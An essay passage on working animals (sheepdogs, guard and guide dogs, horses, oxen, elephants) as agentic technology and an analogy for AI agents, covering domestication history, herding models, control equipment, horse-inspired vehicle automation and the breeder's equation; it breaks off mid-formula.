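# Working animals as humanity's longest-used agentic technology, and how far they are a guide to AI

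## Working animals as tools that pursue goals and adapt

A working animal is one that people keep for a task such as carrying, fighting, herding, guarding or detecting. Dogs were the first, before farming began, and oxen, horses and elephants followed. People still use working animals. *The Perceived Value of Behavioural Traits in Australian Livestock Herding Dogs* (Early, Arnott and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that more than 94,000 herding dogs work in Australia, each doing over A$40,000 worth of labour in its career. Unlike most other equipment, these animals have aims of their own. They respond to what happens around them and decide how to do part of the job without instruction.

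Working animals both pursue goals and adapt, which interests people who think about machines. In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) proposes the history of people and animals as a guide to living with robots. A newer comparison is with the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. For instance, an agent might read a program's files, change them and run the tests until they pass. Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at or does and what its makers intend.

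James Hogg, a Scottish shepherd who became a well-known poet and novelist, wrote a famous account of a dog working on its own. The Border Collie Museum traces it to a letter to *Blackwood's Magazine* of February 1818, and The Spectator reprinted it in 1829. Every year Hogg took charge of about seven hundred newly weaned lambs, which needed watching night and day for the first four days. One year they bolted at midnight. In the version that Edward Jesse printed in *Anecdotes of Dogs* (1858), they ran across the hills in three groups, and it was too dark for Hogg to see his dog, Sirrah. Hogg called out that the lambs were away, and Sirrah left without any further order. Hogg and an assistant searched until dawn without success, then found Sirrah in a ravine, guarding the whole flock. Hogg wrote that the dog had had sole charge of the lambs from midnight until sunrise.

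Hogg told stories for a living and nobody saw what Sirrah did in the dark, so his account is weak evidence of how a dog collects three scattered flocks. Everyday herding is much better attested. The stockdog trainer Denice Rackley divides a gather into an outrun (the dog circles out to find the stock), a lift (it starts them moving) and a fetch (it brings them to the handler). At the lift, the dog has to find what handlers call balance, the spot from which its presence will send the sheep straight towards the handler. That spot changes from one run to the next. According to the American Kennel Club article *lets look at the lift*, an experienced dog has to find it alone because the handler is too far away to read the sheep, decide and get a command across in time. Dogs also restore lost communication themselves. *And what is the test of their cleverness*, an eyewitness account of shepherds'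 dogs, describes a collie that could not hear its master's whistle against the wind, so it ran to a rise where it could watch his hands and feet for signals.

A plough cuts only where the team drags it, and if it hits a boulder it jams or breaks because it cannot adapt.

### What makes a technology agentic

An agentic technology is a means to human ends that itself pursues goals, adapts and chooses some of its actions. This definition needs a test for pursuing goals that excludes cases such as a river flowing to the sea. William James offered a good one in 1890, when he compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Filings blocked by a card press against it for ever, while Romeo climbs a wall or goes round it. Something is goal-directed to the extent that it reaches the same end by different routes when the usual one is blocked. Adaptation is the change in behaviour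 that this requires, whether within seconds (a dog swinging wide as a ewe breaks left) or over months of learning. Autonomy is the share of decisions the animal or machine makes without instruction at that moment.

These definitions don't require a rich inner life. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*, a paper on automated herding, describes an algorithm that only switches between collecting stragglers and driving the flock once it holds together. This produces a side-to-side sweep behind the herd, much like a real sheepdog's. An earlier machine, in the Robot Sheepdog Project, drove a flock of ducks around a circular pen by moving to the side of the flock opposite the goal and then advancing. So a fairly simple rule can pass James's test, at least in a simple enclosure.

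| | Goals it pursues | How it adapts | Autonomy at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plough | None | Not at all | None |
| Water mill | None | Barely: in many mills the turning stone shakes the grain chute, so the feed follows the speed | None |
| Plough ox | Food, rest, relief from the goad | Keeps its footing, learns calls and routine | Low: the ploughman sets the line |
| Ridden horse | Safety, company, relief from pressure | Picks its footing, shies from threats | Low to middling: the rider chooses the route, the horse places its feet |
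| Sheepdog | Holding the flock together and bringing it in | Shifts position as sheep and ground change | Low under close command, nearly total out of sight |
| War elephant | Safety, food, company | Picks its way, reacts to noise and injury | Middling: the driver directs, the animal handles its own body and its opponents |

The mill is the hard case in the table because it has a little feedback, which a strict reader could call adaptation. But it does not look for another source of water when its millrace is blocked.

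Unlike the other animals, the sheepdog has a goal of its own that nearly coincides with its task. *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background*, a 2026 article on the welfare of herding dogs, describes herding as a modified predatory instinct in which the dog watches and steers the flock as a hunter would, without harming it. An ox has no interest in the furrow and walks because walking is better at that moment than the alternative, and the ploughman has to keep it that way. Both animals count as agentic, but the ploughman and the shepherd have different kinds of control over them.

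How much autonomy a working animal has depends on its job as well as its species. Early and colleagues asked Australian handlers to rate the traits they wanted in a herding dog. For mustering, which means moving stock across open country, 489 of 636 rated initiative "extremely valuable", and the survey defined initiative to include working independently. For competitive trials, where a dog takes three sheep round a set course in front of a judge, control was the top-rated trait, with 118 of 130 giving it the highest rating. These ratings describe an ideal dog rather than how real dogs behave, but they show that handlers want more independence from a dog where they can see less.

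### Taming, training and domestication

People often use the words "taming", "training" and "domestication" interchangeably. Taming accustoms an individual animal to people during its lifetime. Training changes an individual's behaviour through reward, punishment and practice. Domestication works on a population. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder defined it in 2015 as a sustained relationship over many generations in which one organism significantly influences the reproduction and care of another to secure a more predictable supply of something it wants. In her definition, both partners benefit.

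A wolf that people feed by hand from puppyhood can form an attachment to them. This takes intensive early handling, according to *Being a Dog* (Tancredi and Cardinali, 2023), and the wolf's trust does not readily extend beyond its carers. New pups do not inherit that trust, so people have to repeat the handling with each generation. Dogs need far less handling because generations of selection have made them more inclined to trust people.

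Zeder's definition has competitors. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tabulates dozens of published definitions and finds no agreement even on whether one organism has to control the other. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping both control and intention. It defines domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people have made, and counts a population as domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. Dogs are a good argument for this approach. Between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, so a definition based on control has trouble with a standard example of a domestic species. The proposed definition also makes the house sparrow a domestic animal. That may well be right as evolutionary biology, but sparrows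 are not working animals. Zeder's definition is more useful here because it includes control, which matters for animals that people breed, direct and answer for.

The two definitions agree on elephants. Asian elephants breed in forests without human help, and people have never controlled their breeding over generations. *Domestication and domination* (Szydlowski, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence: no one has tried to create an elephant breed, and captive elephants keep their wild biology and behaviour after thousands of years of shared history with people. The closest it reports to an exception is the "village elephant" of Sri Lanka, a wild-caught animal that finds its own food, helps to train newly caught juveniles and returns to the forest to mate. One scholar sees some management of breeding in this, but does not call it progress towards domestication. Economics explains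 much of why people did not breed elephants. A pregnancy lasts nearly two years and a calf must be fed for well over a decade before it can do heavy work, so it was cheaper to catch a grown elephant than to raise one.

People tamed and trained elephants but never domesticated them. An army had to start with an essentially wild animal each time, and any reliability the elephants had came from handling and practice alone.

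### When each animal went to work

Two papers published on the same day in March 2026 used ancient genomes to push back the earliest secure genetic evidence for dogs, which had been about 10,900 years old. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identified a dog from about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and another from about 14,300 years ago at Gough's Cave in Britain. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) tested 216 sets of canine remains and could classify 141 of them. The oldest dog in that study, from the Kesslerloch cave in Switzerland, lived 14,200 years ago and was already genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so the lineages had begun to separate well before then.

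Archaeologists had identified some much older bones, from Belgium, Czechia and Siberia, as dogs by their shape. These bones, 28,000 to 34,000 years old, turned out to belong to extinct wolves. Bergström and colleagues caution that a genome showing an animal was not part of the dog lineage does not rule out that people had tamed it. Nobody yet knows where dogs first arose, or with which people.

Dogs were the only domestic animals before farming. People domesticated cattle and other animals about 10,000 years ago, and for a long time they kept cattle mainly for food. Clear evidence of oxen pulling ploughs and wagons dates only from the fourth millennium BCE.

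The date for horses depends on whether one means the spread of modern horses or the first managing, milking and riding. *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, a study of 273 ancient horse genomes, traces modern horses to the lower Volga and Don and finds that they spread rapidly from about 2000 BCE, together with spoke-wheeled chariots. Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, put the change a little earlier. Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, reply that people were managing, milking and riding horses more than a thousand years before that. They point to Botai in Kazakhstan, around 3500 to 3100 BCE, where five of nineteen measurable teeth show the kind of wear that a rope bit produced in their riding experiments. Among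 the Yamnaya, who herded on the steppe north of the Black Sea from about 3200 BCE, several skeletons show changes typical of habitual riders, and dental tartar from two people contained horse milk proteins.

Each of these samples is small, and critics reject most of them; some think the Botai horses were hunted game. The disagreement is partly about the word "domesticated". The geneticists accept that people tamed horses earlier, but they reserve the word for the later herds, which were closely bred and had genes for endurance and calm. A ridden horse is a working animal whatever its genes, so the disputed earlier date is the relevant one for the history of work. Current evidence shows only that horses began working sometime between 3500 and 2200 BCE.

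War elephants came last. The historian Thomas Trautmann, in *Elephants and Kings* (2015), dates their invention to between roughly 1000 and 500 BCE in northern India. Alexander's army faced large numbers of them at the Hydaspes in 326 BCE.

### Whether an animal can be a technology

Historians of technology have defended calling working animals a technology. Edmund Russell argued in "The Garden in the Machine" (2004) that organisms people have shaped to serve human ends belong in the history of technology alongside machines. Clay McShane and Joel Tarr gave *The Horse in the City* (2007) the subtitle "Living Machines in the Nineteenth Century". The phrase fits how owners of American city horses valued their animals, by the feed they ate, the hauling they did and the price their carcasses would bring.

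The obvious reply is that the horse, unlike the streetcar, had no designer. Recent work on domestication strengthens this reply. Spengler and colleagues describe a field moving away from the idea that domestication was deliberate and rapid, and towards the view that it was slow and unintended. Lord and colleagues give the example of chickens, whose wild ancestors came to human settlements for the rice more than five hundred years before people made a habit of eating them. Early breeders therefore can't be described as engineers who planned far ahead.

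But a technology does not need a designer at its origin. A pebble becomes a tool when someone picks it up to crack nuts. People then deliberately adapted animals for work by choosing which dogs to mate for herding, making bits and harnesses to fit, and training each animal for its job. Part of the objection still holds, because a breeder who gets a dog that works has only a rough idea why, whereas a wheelwright knows what every spoke is for.

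The complaint that calling animals "technology" ignores their interests is harder to answer, and it is partly right. Szydlowski and colleagues treat words such as "domesticated" as instruments of power, and the elephant trade supports this view. Owners call wild-caught elephants domesticated to get round the international treaty on trade in endangered species, and governments that class elephants as livestock can avoid passing laws for their welfare. But the label can also help elephants. The elephant specialist Richard Lair knows that they are not domesticated but prefers the word anyway, because livestock departments have more money than conservation bodies. People also ranked working animals low long before historians called them technology. *Wild Meets Domestic in the Near Eastern Neolithic* notes that hunters tend to regard wild animals as equals, often as persons with souls, while people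 who keep domestic animals usually see them as lesser beings.

"Technology", as used above, describes a role that an animal fills for people. The word does not settle what people owe the animal, much as "employee" does not settle what a firm owes its staff. A good account of working animals as technology has to include their interests, because their goals at work grow out of those interests. For example, a badly fitted bit can hurt a horse and make it bolt, which is both a welfare problem and a control problem.

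### Whether animals are the longest-used case

People under command seem to be an older example than working animals. A slave or a conscript pursues goals, adapts and makes decisions while serving someone else's ends, and Aristotle called the slave a living tool. Informal command is the stronger case, because parents sent children on errands and somebody directed the hunt long before anyone kept a dog, although such orders leave no archaeological evidence. Lewis Mumford argued in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that the first complex machine consisted of human bodies, in the disciplined labour gangs that built the pyramids, but that machine is about five thousand years old, a third of the age of the Pınarbaşı dog.

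If people used as tools count as technology, they have been in use longer than working animals. The usual response is to restrict "technology" to things other than people. There are decent grounds for this, because a person can understand the purpose of an order, bargain over it, or take the master's place, and calling people equipment adopts the slaveholder's point of view. With that restriction made explicit, the defensible claim is that working animals are the longest-used agentic technology apart from human beings.

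The ancient genomes show that dogs lived alongside people, but not that they worked for them. A dog buried with two people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany about 14,300 years ago had survived an illness that would have killed it without prolonged nursing, which suggests affection more than usefulness. Dogs may have helped with hunting by then, but this is unproven. Firm evidence of work comes later, from Zhokhov Island in the Siberian Arctic, where archaeologists found parts of sleds together with the remains of dogs from about 9,500 years ago. Even by that later date, dogs were pulling loads about four thousand years before the first clear signs of oxen pulling ploughs.

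## How people steer an animal and how much they leave to it

Anyone who works with an animal has to decide how much of the job to leave to it, and four arrangements cover most of the range. A rider holds the reins and can correct the horse at any moment. A shepherd whistles occasional commands to a sheepdog and lets the dog decide how to carry them out. A farmer leaves a guard dog with a flock, unsupervised. A blind person works with a guide dog whose job includes refusing commands to walk into danger.

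The horse, the sheepdog and the guard dog differ in how often a person steps in. A guide dog's handler holds its harness all the time, yet the dog makes the final decision on whether to leave the kerb. A guard dog decides nearly everything itself but overrules nobody, because nobody is there. An animal's autonomy is therefore separate from its right to overrule a person.

### Continuous control of a ridden horse

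A bridle holds a bit, usually a metal bar, in the gap between a horse's front and back teeth, and the rider moves it with the reins. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report on automated vehicles, lists other signals riders use, including leg pressure, seat movements, weight shifts and a few words such as "whoa". To turn, the rider shifts weight, closes a leg against the horse's side and takes up or gives a little rein. The rider feels the horse begin to bend through the seat and hands, then eases off or asks for more. The rider also gets information from the horse by feeling it hesitate or seeing its ears turn towards something it has noticed.

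A horse weighs around half a tonne, so a rider can't hold one by strength. The reins carry signals, which work only while the horse responds to them. Flemisch and colleagues cite the riding teacher Mary Wanless, who says that inconsistent handling makes a horse more and more rigid, until it may ignore the rider altogether.

Even when a rider controls it closely, a horse places its own feet. Its long muzzle hides the ground just in front of it, so at a run it relies on what it saw several strides earlier. A rider who changes course at the last moment sends it onto ground it has not looked at.

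Riders can also let the horse decide more than where to put its feet, and take back control within a second. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider dictates pace and line. On a loose rein, the horse finds its own way while the rider does something else, such as roping a steer, but the rider still feels every stride and can shorten the rein. A cart driver has no seat or leg contact and controls the horse only with reins, whip and voice. The German equestrian federation teaches drivers to turn by yielding the outside rein instead of pulling the inside one. Most people who drive horses for a living pull left to go left, which Flemisch and colleagues accept as good enough.

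Tight control takes up most of one person's attention for one animal. A shepherd with several hundred sheep on a hillside can't afford that.

### Intermittent commands to a sheepdog

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) lists the usual English commands for a sheepdog. "Come-bye" sends the dog clockwise round the sheep and "away" sends it anticlockwise. "Walk up" brings it straight towards them, "stand" halts it, "look back" sends it to fetch sheep it has left behind, and "that'll do" ends the job. The shepherd chooses the manoeuvre but leaves the path and speed to the dog, which works out how wide to swing and when to slow down, adjusting as the sheep move.

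Shepherds have directed dogs by voice and whistle for at least 450 years. *My Kingdom for a Barking Dog!* (Theunissen, 2025) quotes John Caius, who in 1576 described a dog that gathered and drove sheep at its master's voice, whistle or hiss, while the shepherd hardly moved his feet. In 1749 the farmer William Ellis wanted a dog to obey every whistled command and otherwise leave the sheep alone. He thought a lame shepherd and a lazy dog made the best pair, because sheep do not eat when a dog keeps them moving.

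Yadav and colleagues tested what a person gains by letting a helper work out its own path. Players in a virtual-reality game had 90 seconds per attempt to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen with a simulated dog. In one version they steered the dog continuously with a joystick. In the other they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and software worked out the dog's path from the outline of the flock. Players did better with the buttons and found the work less taxing. However, the test favored commands because the software always knew where every animal was. With a real dog, a shepherd gains from whistling commands instead of steering only if the dog is good at its job.

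### How hunting became herding

Much of that skill comes from hunting. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a 2026 review, describes the hunting sequence that dogs inherited from wolves: orient towards the prey, stare at it, stalk it, chase it, grab it with a bite, kill it, tear the carcass open and eat. People bred herding dogs from animals that stared, stalked and chased without doing damage, which strengthened the early steps and weakened the later ones. When a dog stares at sheep and stalks them, they bunch together and move off, as they would with a wolf.

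The sequence stops at different points in different breeds. A Border Collie usually stops at the chase, as the American Kennel Club's *Why Does My Dog Herd My Kids?* explains, while an Australian Cattle Dog goes on to the grab-bite and nips cattle on the heels. Dogs can refrain from biting even when repeatedly provoked. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions* recorded dogs working sheep in yards and found that none bit a sheep, although a single sheep broke away from the flock more than three times a minute on average.

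Border Collies still have the later steps of the hunting sequence, so "cut short" is a slightly misleading description. In *How Dogs Work*, Coppinger and Feinstein (2015) describe feeding stillborn calves to Border Collies and to Anatolian shepherds, a breed that guards livestock. The collies tore the calves open and ate them, but the guard dogs could not get into the carcasses until people cut them open. So a collie can still do what a wolf does with a dead animal. Breeding weakened the step from chasing a live sheep to biting it, and training has to help keep that step weak. Some shepherds wanted a controlled bite. Ellis, for example, expected a dog to seize a ewe by the ear and hold her until he arrived.

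It is unclear how far breeders planned this. A competitor in the early sheepdog trials said he first saw a dog control sheep with its stare in 1875. But Hogg had already written in 1829 about the glare of his dog Hector, who spent whole days indoors watching and pointing at the farm cat. Theunissen therefore concludes that the trials exaggerated an existing style. More recently, Jeong and colleagues found a distinctive gene variant in working-line Border Collies that is associated with chasing and biting, as Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports. Jeong called the evidence for selection "suggestive, not conclusive" in Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*.

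### A rule for collecting and driving

Bringing a flock to a gate takes more than an urge to stalk and chase, because the dog also has to choose where to stand. *Solving the shepherding problem* (Strömbom, Mann and colleagues, 2014) showed that this choice might take very little calculation. Later work on automated herding took up the paper's rule of switching between collecting and driving.

The simulated sheep come first. A sheep more than 65 metres from the dog grazes. A sheep closer than that picks a new heading by adding up several pulls:

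$$H' = 0.5\,H + 1.05\,C + 2\,R_a + 1\,R_s + 0.3\,\varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the sheep's current direction, $C$ points towards the middle of its nearest neighbours, $R_a$ points away from any sheep closer than a distance $r_a$, $R_s$ points away from the dog, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The pull towards the neighbours (1.05) is slightly stronger than the push from the dog (1), so the sheep bunch instead of scattering when the dog approaches, as real sheep do.

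The dog measures how far the most distant sheep is from the centre of the flock and compares this with a threshold that depends on the number of sheep, $N$:

$$f(N) = r_a N^{2/3}$$

If any sheep is beyond the threshold, the dog heads for a point behind the farthest one, so that the sheep will run back towards the others. If every sheep is within the threshold, the dog heads for a point behind the whole flock and drives it towards the target. If the dog comes within $3r_a$ of any sheep, it stands still.

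For 46 sheep, $N^{2/3}$ is about 12.8. The distances then depend on $r_a$, which Strömbom and colleagues usually set at 2 metres but at 1 metre when they compare the model with real sheep.

| For a flock of 46 | Formula | $r_a$ = 2 m | $r_a$ = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog collects if a sheep is farther from the centre than | $r_a N^{2/3}$ | 25.7 m | 12.8 m |
| When driving, it aims for a point behind the flock by | $r_a \sqrt{N}$ | 13.6 m | 6.8 m |
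| When collecting, it aims for a point behind the stray by | $r_a$ | 2 m | 1 m |
| It stands still if a sheep is closer than | $3r_a$ | 6 m | 3 m |

The dog doesn't normally reach its collecting point, because it has to stop before it gets that close to the sheep. It moves towards the stray, stops, and starts again once the sheep has moved away.

The exponent is a modelling choice. Strömbom and colleagues explain that a threshold of $r_a\sqrt{N}$ would suit a perfectly circular flock, and that they raised the power to two thirds to allow for a ragged one. For 46 sheep, this makes the threshold nearly twice as large. Doubling the flock raises the threshold by about 59 per cent, so the dog tolerates more spread in a bigger flock, but not in proportion to the number of sheep.

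The simulation was compared with 46 real merino ewes and one experienced Australian Kelpie in a five-hectare field. All the animals wore GPS loggers, and the dog's only instruction was "bring them home". In three runs on separate days, the dog was most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock, as in the simulation, and it divided its time between collecting and driving in similar proportions. This is modest evidence, because there was only one dog and three runs, and several parameters were chosen to fit. It shows that the rule is enough to produce movement like a sheepdog's, but a real dog could be doing something else that produces similar movement.

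The rule worked every time when each simulated sheep was drawn to at least 53 per cent of the flock, or about 25 neighbours in a flock of 46. When sheep attended to only a few neighbours, the flock split into groups and the dog often failed. When Strömbom and colleagues limited the dog to the nearest 20 sheep at a time, it brought in the whole of a flock of 201 in 56 out of 100 runs. In many of the failures the dog got stuck between two groups. The researchers suggest that a command from a person could free it, which fairly describes the purpose of intermittent commands.

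### Why three sheep can be harder than fifty

At the first recorded British sheepdog trials, at Bala in Wales in 1873, ten dogs each had to put three mountain sheep into a pen. Theunissen found in the press report that only two managed it. The other dogs lost sheep up the hill or among the spectators, and one shepherd picked up a sheep and threw it into the pen.

The collect-and-drive rule does not explain why so few sheep gave so much trouble, since three sheep can hardly spread out. *Controlling noisy herds* (Chakrabortty and Bhamla, 2024) offers an explanation. A sheep on its own runs from a dog, a sheep in a big flock pushes towards the middle, and a sheep in a group of five or fewer keeps switching between the two. The paper's model tracks only whether each sheep faces the dog, faces away or stands side-on, and not its position. In it, a sheep may turn away from the dog, copy another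 sheep or turn at random, responding to one influence at a time rather than averaging them.

The model uses two quantities from shepherds' vocabulary, pressure and lightness. Pressure is how strongly the dog affects a sheep facing it, compared with the influence of other sheep. Lightness is how strongly the dog affects a sheep standing side-on, compared with one facing it, so a "light" sheep reacts whichever way it stands and a "heavy" one hardly reacts until it looks at the dog. Light sheep are easier to herd but hard to split into two groups, which trials also require, because they panic when the dog and the handler close in from opposite sides. Very heavy sheep are also hard to split, and sheep in between are the easiest. More pressure turns the sheep the right way faster, but it does not keep them that way for longer, because that depends on chance.

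A dog therefore has to wait for the right moment to push the sheep. Bhamla Lab's *Controlling Noisy Herds*, which describes the version published in 2026, reports on more than 25 hours of trial footage. In 82 per cent of cases, sheep moved only after they had lined up correctly, and when any sheep turned off course, the moving group halted in 83 per cent of cases. Dogs crouched and waited until the sheep faced the right way, then pushed. But the footage shows trial dogs, which Theunissen argues have become sporting animals whose style many working shepherds dislike. The footage is better evidence for how to control a few nervous sheep than for ordinary farm work.

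The collect-and-drive model also leaves out differences between individual sheep. Jadhav, Pasqua and colleagues (2024), in *Collective responses of flocking sheep to a herding dog*, fitted 14 sheep and a dog with radio tags and found a hierarchy among the sheep, with some leading changes of direction and others following. A dog that can tell which sheep the others follow has information that the flock's centre of mass does not provide.

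### Standing duty with the flock

A livestock guard dog lives with the sheep day and night, often with no person in sight. It protects them mostly by staying near the flock, looking large, and barking at intruders. The farmer gives no commands while it works, so nearly all the control has to come earlier, through the choice of dog and the way it grows up.

Guard dogs need the opposite of a collie's temperament. Coppinger and Feinstein report that Maremmas, an Italian guarding breed, show almost none of the hunting sequence towards sheep and will watch a ball roll past without chasing it. Border Collies had up to four times as much dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal and movement, in some parts of the brain. Upbringing also matters, because a puppy forms its social attachments in a short period that starts at about four weeks old and ends between eight and twelve. If it spends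 that period among lambs, it will stay close to sheep as an adult without further training.

Dogs can form this attachment to the wrong object. In the Abruzzi mountains of Italy, Coppinger and Feinstein saw dogs that stayed behind when the flock went out to graze and barked at anyone who approached the milk cans. They concluded that the dogs had bonded with the cans, which smell of sheep. Other dogs followed the sheep so faithfully that they abandoned the shepherd.

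Coppinger and Feinstein studied about fifteen hundred guard dogs and placed many of them on working farms. About 70 per cent of the dogs from most guarding breeds succeeded. Of a hundred Castro Laboreiros, a Portuguese breed with a local reputation as a guardian, only 20 per cent did, and the rest chased sheep. The breed's movements resembled a collie's more than a Maremma's. The dogs were placed with cooperating ranchers and not in a randomised trial, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. It also shows that a breed's reputation can be a poor guide to how its dogs will work. The success rates do not measure how many sheep the dogs saved.

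Most of the failures that Coppinger and Feinstein describe came from the dog and went unnoticed for a while, as one would expect with nobody watching. A puppy that starts to chase may link chasing with stalking or biting, which makes it useless as a guardian. They advised farmers to house such puppies where they could see and smell sheep but had no room to run, and the chasing often disappeared for lack of practice. Overfed dogs also wandered about and bothered the sheep.

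How guard dogs treat passers-by is a harder problem because it results from the way the dogs are raised. Coppinger and Feinstein raised puppies with lambs and little human handling. The puppies became gentle with sheep, but as adults they tended to be shy of people and were sometimes aggressive towards them. A farmer can handle the puppies more, but a dog that likes people has a reason to leave the flock when hikers come by. No one is there to call off a guard dog that misjudges a stranger, so the farmer has to settle in advance how it will treat people it has never met.

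### Refusal as part of the job

Guide dog schools call a dog's refusal of an unsafe command "intelligent disobedience". At a road crossing, the blind handler listens to the traffic and decides when to go, because dogs can't read traffic lights, then tells the dog to go forward. The dog obeys only if the way is safe, according to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How Does a Dog Know When to Cross the Street?*. If a car is coming, the dog stays on the kerb, and the handler waits and tries again.

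A guide dog and its handler cross a road only when both agree. This makes sense because the handler knows the route and can hear the pattern of the traffic, while the dog can see the cars. The same arrangement covers other dangers. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives the example of a command that would take the handler off the edge of a subway platform, and the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes a dog that notices a wide gap between the kerb and a bus.

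A guide dog may refuse to go forward, but it may not choose another destination or decide that the trip is a bad idea. When it does refuse, it has to be firm, because a dog that gave in to insistence would fail when the handler was most sure of a mistaken command. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* says that the dog should stay put however strongly the handler urges it on.

When a guide dog refuses to cross a clear road, it wastes a few seconds, but if it misses a car, both dog and handler can be killed. It is therefore better to train the dog to refuse too often than too rarely. A sheepdog that refused as often would be a nuisance, because most of its refusals would protect nobody and the sheep would get away.

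These accounts come from schools and trainers, who have good reason to show the dogs at their best. They establish what the dogs learn to do, but not how often a dog overlooks a car or refuses to move when there is no danger. The handler's judgement of the traffic is still the main safeguard, with the dog's refusal as a backup.

### Taking choices away

Handlers do not rely on signals and upbringing alone. They also use equipment and surgery that make some behaviour impossible, painful or less attractive.

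A hobble is a short strap that joins a horse's front legs. The horse can shuffle from one patch of grass to the next but cannot take full strides, so a traveller can turn it loose overnight without a fence. The hobble takes away the horse's decision to leave, although some horses learn to canter with both front feet together and get away. It also takes away flight, a horse's main defence, and a hobbled horse that panics can fall or rub its legs raw.

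Blinkers block a harness horse's view to the side and rear. Without them, the horse can see almost all the way around itself, including the cart always just behind it, the whip and the traffic, and it has to decide whether any of these is worth running from. With blinkers on, it doesn't have to make that decision, but the driver has to watch those areas for it. The horse also still hears what it can't see, and an unexplained noise may alarm it more than a visible cart would.

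A nose ring goes through the soft tissue between a bull's nostrils. Pulling on it hurts the bull, so a person can lead an animal ten times their weight. A hard jerk can tear the tissue, and the ring has no effect once the handler lets go of the rope. An elephant driver's hook also works by causing pain, and some war elephant drivers carried a chisel to kill an animal they could no longer stop.

Castration changes what a male animal wants to do, whereas a hobble or nose ring only restrains him. Removing the testicles cuts off most of his testosterone, which reduces fighting, mounting and roaming in search of females. This is why ploughmen worked oxen, which are castrated male cattle, and why cavalries used so many geldings, which are castrated male horses. Some geldings still mount mares and drive off rivals. Castration also causes pain, risks infection and prevents breeding. A farmer who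 castrates a calf before it has ever worked can't breed from it if it turns out to be the best ox in the district.

### Loose rein and tight rein in vehicles

Flemisch and colleagues described riding in such detail because they wanted a better way to share control with a machine. By the end of the twentieth century, airliners could fly most of a route by themselves, but the pilots supervising the automation often lost track of it. Researchers kept hearing pilots ask, "What is it doing now?" A pilot typed in a heading or an altitude and the aircraft acted on it, but the pilot could not feel through the controls what it would do next.

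The "H-metaphor" (H for horse) is a proposal for vehicles that behave like a ridden horse. A cyclist hurrying through a crowded park can't read a map without stopping, because the bicycle will run into whatever lies ahead. A mounted policeman in the same park can look around and talk to people while the horse avoids the trees. In the proposed vehicle, the driver or pilot would hold a control stick that pushes back. With a light grip, or "loose rein", the vehicle would steer round obstacles while the person felt through the stick what it was about to do. With a firmer grip, the person would take direct control. If the person gave no direction or passed out, the vehicle would put itself in a safe state, for instance by stopping.

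Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged limits to the comparison. Horses make mistakes, riding takes a lot of training, and in 2003 nobody could build anything as capable as a horse. They left open whether loose and tight rein should be two distinct modes or the ends of a continuous scale. The choice affects safety, because two modes bring back the old risk that the person is mistaken about which one is on.

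A horse avoids trees because hitting one would hurt, and it had that interest before anyone rode it. The interest doesn't reliably extend to the rider's body, so a horse may walk under a branch that is too low for the rider. A vehicle starts with no such interest, so its designers have to specify everything it should avoid, including for the sake of the people inside.

The idea led to a long line of research. In 2006 Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues applied it to aircraft. NASA, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich built a prototype for cars, and Flemisch (2008) presented the first data from driving simulators. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compared the horse-inspired design with Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver picks a manoeuvre and the car carries it out, much as a shepherd gives a dog the command "come-bye". Both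 designs had produced prototypes and pilot data.

The group's most widely used result may be a by-product, the scale from fully manual to fully automated driving that it drew up to place loose and tight rein among other arrangements. Flemisch later described it as a forerunner of the SAE levels, the 0-to-5 scale that carmakers and regulators now use to state how much of the driving a car does by itself.

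## Breeding animals to be docile

Breeding changes a whole population, whereas reins, whistles and blinkers work on one animal at a time. People who choose which animals breed can make each generation slightly easier to handle, as long as the animals differ in temperament and their young inherit some of that difference. A farmer who slaughters the bull that gored him and keeps a quiet one is doing this, whether or not he thinks of it as breeding. If this works, the animals become docile, meaning that they show little fear of people or aggression towards them and readily accept handling and direction.

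### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the effect of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$, the response, is how far the population's average moves in one generation. $S$, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the breeding animals and that of the population they came from. $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes whose effects add up and so pass reliably from parent to young.

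Suppose a farmer scores foxes for tameness and breeds only the tamest, which average ten points more than the rest. If the heritability is 0.35, their cubs will average three and a half points more. The other six and a half points of the parents' advantage came from upbringing, luck on the day of the test and gene combinations that break up when two parents' genes mix.

The figure of 0.35 comes from *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), which reported that about 35 per cent of the variation in how farm foxes defended themselves against an experimenter was genetic. Trut's team had crossed foxes of different temperaments and moved newborns and embryos between mothers. *Fear and Foxes* (Simpson, 2020) reports that cubs took after their genetic parents more than the vixen that reared them.

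The selection differential depends on how choosy the breeder is. If tameness follows a bell curve and the breeder keeps every animal above some cut-off, the differential in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is

$$i = \frac{\phi(z)}{p}$$

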